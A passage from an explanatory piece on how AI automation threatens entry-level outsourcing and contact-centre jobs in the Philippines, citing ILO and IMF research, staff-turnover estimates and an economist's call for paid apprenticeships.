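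The loss matters more than its size suggests, according to an International Labour Organization working paper cited by Revelio. The jobs most exposed to automation make up a small share of employment in lower-income countries, but a large share of them are the entry-level office jobs that have led women and young people into stable work. A June 2026 review by the organisation found that large-scale displacement remained limited, according to The Straits Times. Both findings can be true, because an economy can lose a main route into office work while its total employment hardly changes.

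In *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, Cucio and Hennig (2025) find that young, female, urban and college-educated workers in the Philippines are among the most exposed to AI. They also find that outsourcing has a higher share of jobs at risk of displacement than any other sector.

For now, newcomers depend more on staff turnover than on growth. If Philippine contact centres lost 11% of their staff each year, the lower of the two American estimates, they would need about 185,000 recruits to replace them, three times the number of jobs they added in 2025. Employers would therefore still hire many beginners if the industry stopped growing, but almost none if they stopped replacing staff who left. Punongbayan warns that employers could demand experienced workers while automating the simple tasks on which beginners learn,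 and recommends paid apprenticeships.
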